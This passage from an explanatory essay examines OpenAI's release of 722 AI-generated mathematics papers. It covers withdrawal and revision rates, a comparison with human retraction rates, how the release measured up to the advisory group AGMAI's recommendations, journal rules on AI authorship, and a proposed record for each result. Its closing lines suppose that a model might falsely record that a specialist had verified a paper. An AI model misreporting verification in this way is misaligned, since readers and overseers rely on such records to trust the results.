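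The other two papers may have contained no mistake of their own. If people working elsewhere had written them, they might not have heard about the error for months. A single repository has an advantage here, because the company that had released all three papers could withdraw them together.

### Why 0.4% and 2.4% are not error rates

OpenAI keeps the repository's change log in history.md. In the first days after the release, the log listed three withdrawals, 14 revised papers and 13 citation updates. Leech and colleagues gave the same numbers of withdrawals and repairs on 10 October. Readers can check the log for later changes before using a paper from the release.

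Of the 722 papers, three (0.4%) were withdrawn. Adding the 14 revisions brings the total to 17 (2.4%). These percentages count only the papers whose faults OpenAI had acknowledged after a few days, not all papers that had faults.

Most of the papers had hardly been read. If specialists had carefully checked only 72 of the 722 papers and found all 17 faults there, the fault rate among checked papers would be 24%, compared with 2.4% if they had checked every paper. The log doesn't record how many papers anyone had checked, so we can't tell from it which rate is closer to the truth.

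The log lists 13 citation updates, but it may be missing many more. If the manuscripts were like ProofCouncil's ten answers in First Proof's October test, 30% of them, or about 217, would need better citations. Ten answers are a small sample, and OpenAI's internal model may cite more carefully than ProofCouncil. But it would be a remarkable improvement if only 13 manuscripts needed better citations, and it is more likely that few people had checked.

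Counting affected papers also overstates the number of independent errors, because the three withdrawals came from one mistake. It also gives equal weight to all 14 revisions, which could include anything from a missing condition to a gap in a central lemma. A formal proof should make a false theorem much less likely, so the errors are probably concentrated in the papers without one. If all 17 affected papers were among the roughly 397 without Lean proofs, the rate for that group would be 4.3%.

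Even if each paper is unlikely to contain an error, a result that depends on several papers can have a high risk of being wrong. The result on Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, depends on two other papers from the release. If each of the three papers had, hypothetically, an independent 5% chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Checking the main paper perfectly would remove only about a third of that risk.

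### Comparison with papers written by people

Leech and colleagues describe repairs of this kind as normal in frontier mathematics. That is reasonable, since mathematicians have long found mistakes in new proofs, including famous ones. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and a referee's questions exposed a gap that took until September 1994 to repair. However, a single case doesn't show how often new proofs need such repairs.

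Retractions are easier to count. *What a massive database of retracted papers reveals about science publishing's "death penalty"* (Brainard and You, 2018) puts the rate across all fields at about four in 10,000 papers. OpenAI's three withdrawals amount to about 42 in 10,000, roughly ten times that rate. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, though, because retracted papers had already passed peer review, and many journals use retraction mainly for misconduct or serious error. Mathematicians who find a fatal mistake in a preprint usually withdraw it, which doesn't count as a journal retraction.

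The comparison could also be unfair in the other direction, because readers have had years to find faults in human-written papers, while the October count covers a few days. But few new papers get as much attention in their first week as these did.

In a fair test, specialists would spend the same time reading new AI-generated manuscripts and new human preprints from the same fields, without knowing which were which. They would use one definition of a serious error and report every paper they read, including those with no faults. The test would need many papers, because if specialists found serious errors in five of 50, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can tell from the log whether these papers are better or worse than human ones.

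### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to do

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had told AI companies what it wanted from such a release. The group is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group instead.

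Members receive no payment from OpenAI. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they signed nothing limiting what they say in public beyond the usual confidentiality requirements. The group can only advise, so it should not get the blame or credit for what OpenAI released.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve, and its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on the more than 600 replies. It recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a paper post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. Its detailed requests apply to papers that nobody yet understands.

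The table compares the main requests with the 6 October release. The second column is based on OpenAI's announcement and on the accounts by Constantin and by Leech and colleagues.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use | Not met. The model was unreleased, and OpenAI said it would continue such tests |
| Search the literature and cite the first source of each idea, even if the model rediscovered it | Partly met at best. OpenAI promised better citations in future releases |
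| Have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Unevenly met. Specialists found some papers very hard to read |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Partly met. OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, but kept old versions and gave each paper a citation block |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning for every result | Mostly not met. OpenAI called it an "internal frontier model" and gave prompts and summaries for ten results |
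| Publish the time and estimated cost of every result | Mostly not met. OpenAI gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalize proofs where possible, and state clearly how far each formalization goes | Partly met. Fewer than half had a Lean proof |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Partly met. OpenAI said that it had posed about 4,000 problems |
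| Help pay for the work of understanding the results | Promised. OpenAI said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Without the missing prompts, nobody outside OpenAI can see whether an employee supplied a useful hint or pointed the model to a particular paper. Readers can learn very little from the ten prompts out of 372 that OpenAI published unless they know how it picked them. If nearly every result really did come from a single prompt, publishing all the prompts would have taken little effort.

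The average cost has a similar weakness, because OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives it for "the average result", which would leave out the roughly 3,600 problems without a result. The average also hides any difference in cost between an easy counterexample and a 199-page proof. Leech and colleagues suspect that the zeta function paper took far more than three hours.

On access, OpenAI answered that it needs to evaluate internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists, and that it was working to release this one responsibly. The objection is not to testing a model before release, which is sensible, but to using those months to collect famous theorems. AGMAI warned that this could create a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. Access would also help with corrections, because a reader could ask the same model to explain a doubtful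 step or try the original prompt again.

AGMAI's requests can conflict, because it wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible but also to search the literature and rewrite every paper first. OpenAI had only seven days between the recommendations and the release to do this for 722 papers. It could have released the theorem statements and proofs in smaller batches, beginning with those that had Lean proofs, and said when the rest would follow. Mathematicians working on the same problems would then have known what was coming, and specialists would have had time to read each batch.

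The group also wanted someone other than the AI companies to decide how to spend the money for understanding the results, and suggested nonprofit institutions that already give out research grants. OpenAI promised funding in its announcement but did not say who will choose the projects. Who chooses them could affect corrections, since a company has more interest in paying for workshops on its best results than in paying people to look for errors in the others.

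### Preprint servers and journals

OpenAI bypassed the rules that most mathematical papers have to follow by using its own repository. Mathematicians usually post a paper on arXiv before submitting it to a journal. arXiv's moderators check that a submission is suitable but do not referee it.

In January 2023 arXiv announced that authors may not list a generative AI tool as an author and should report significant use of one in line with the standards of their field. Under the policy, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, including any incorrect references, plagiarism or errors, however they were produced.

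Journals adopted similar rules in the same year. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many publishers follow, says that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, and that authors who use one should disclose which tool they used and how. Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones Mathematicae*, also does not accept language models as authors and requires authors to document any use of them other than for copy-editing. Publishers have been revising these rules as AI systems improve, so authors should read the current version before they submit.

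These rules were written for people who use AI to help with a paper. They are harder to apply when the AI system found the proof and the person submitting it does not understand it. That person can promise to take responsibility, but can't answer a referee's question about the hardest step. The AGMAI recommendations avoid this by keeping such papers out of the usual route until somebody understands them.

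Mathematicians have not yet agreed what should replace that route. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends connected, curated repositories and new publication formats for databases and exposition. It leaves the wider question of publication to a possible later summit. A repository run by mathematicians would meet AGMAI's demand for independence, but somebody would have to curate it, and the report acknowledges that such changes may temporarily increase the burden on academic staff.

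### What to publish with each result

A company could meet most of readers' needs by attaching to each result a short record that gives a contact address, a version history, a list of dependencies and a statement of which parts someone has verified.

The contact address should reach a named person who can correct the paper. Stephen Miller's unanswered messages to OpenAI suggest that a general press address is not enough. The record should also give a time limit for a first reply and link to a public list of reported problems. Without that list, several specialists may each spend a day finding the same error.

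The version history should record what changed and why it matters. Readers need to check the argument again after a proof is replaced, but not after a typo is corrected. Old versions need to stay available because other papers may have cited them. A withdrawn paper should keep its page, with the reason for the withdrawal at the top.

The list of dependencies should name every other unpublished result that the proof uses, with its version. One of the two papers behind the result on Hilbert's tenth problem is dated 7 October, a day later than the paper that relies on it, so a reader needs to know whether the later version still proves exactly what the earlier paper needs. Each paper's list should also name the papers that use it. When an author withdraws a result, everything that depends on it should be marked as unproved until someone has checked whether it still holds.

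Verification status needs more detail than a yes or no. More than one of the suggested levels below can apply to the same result.

| Status | What the record should name |
|---|---|
| Nobody has checked the proof | The date of the first version |
| An AI model has reviewed it | The model, the version of the paper and the objections it raised |
| A specialist has read it | The person, the parts that they read and any step they could not check |
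| Lean has accepted a formal proof | The theorem, its axioms and any standard results that it assumes |
| A person has compared the formal statement with the paper | The person and the version of the paper |
| Someone has proved the result independently | The other paper, and whether it proves the full theorem |

A paper's status can improve without any change to the manuscript. For example, the release included a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of at most 9/4, the lowest yet. Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have since proved this bound again. A record that still described the October manuscript as unchecked would understate its status.

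If the imaginary manuscript on Mantel's theorem had been part of a bulk release, its record might have looked like this after one correction:

> **Result 12, version 2 (9 October).** If lines join pairs of n dots and no three dots are all joined to each other, there are at most n²/4 lines.
>
> **Contact:** [name and address]. We reply to reports of errors within five working days.
>
> **Changes:** Version 1 omitted the starting case n = 1, so it did not prove the theorem for odd n. Version 2 adds this case. The theorem's statement is unchanged. Version 1 is still available at [link].
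>
> **Depends on:** No other result in this release.
>
> **Used by:** Results 31 and 40. Result 31 uses the theorem only for even n, so the error did not affect it. We are rechecking Result 40.
>
> **Verification:** [Name] read all of version 2 and found no gaps. There is no Lean proof. Nobody has yet searched for earlier uses of the method.

Writing 722 such records by hand would take a long time, but a model could draft most of the entries from the manuscripts and logs. People would have to confirm the verification entries, since a model that invents references could also falsely record that someone had read a paper.
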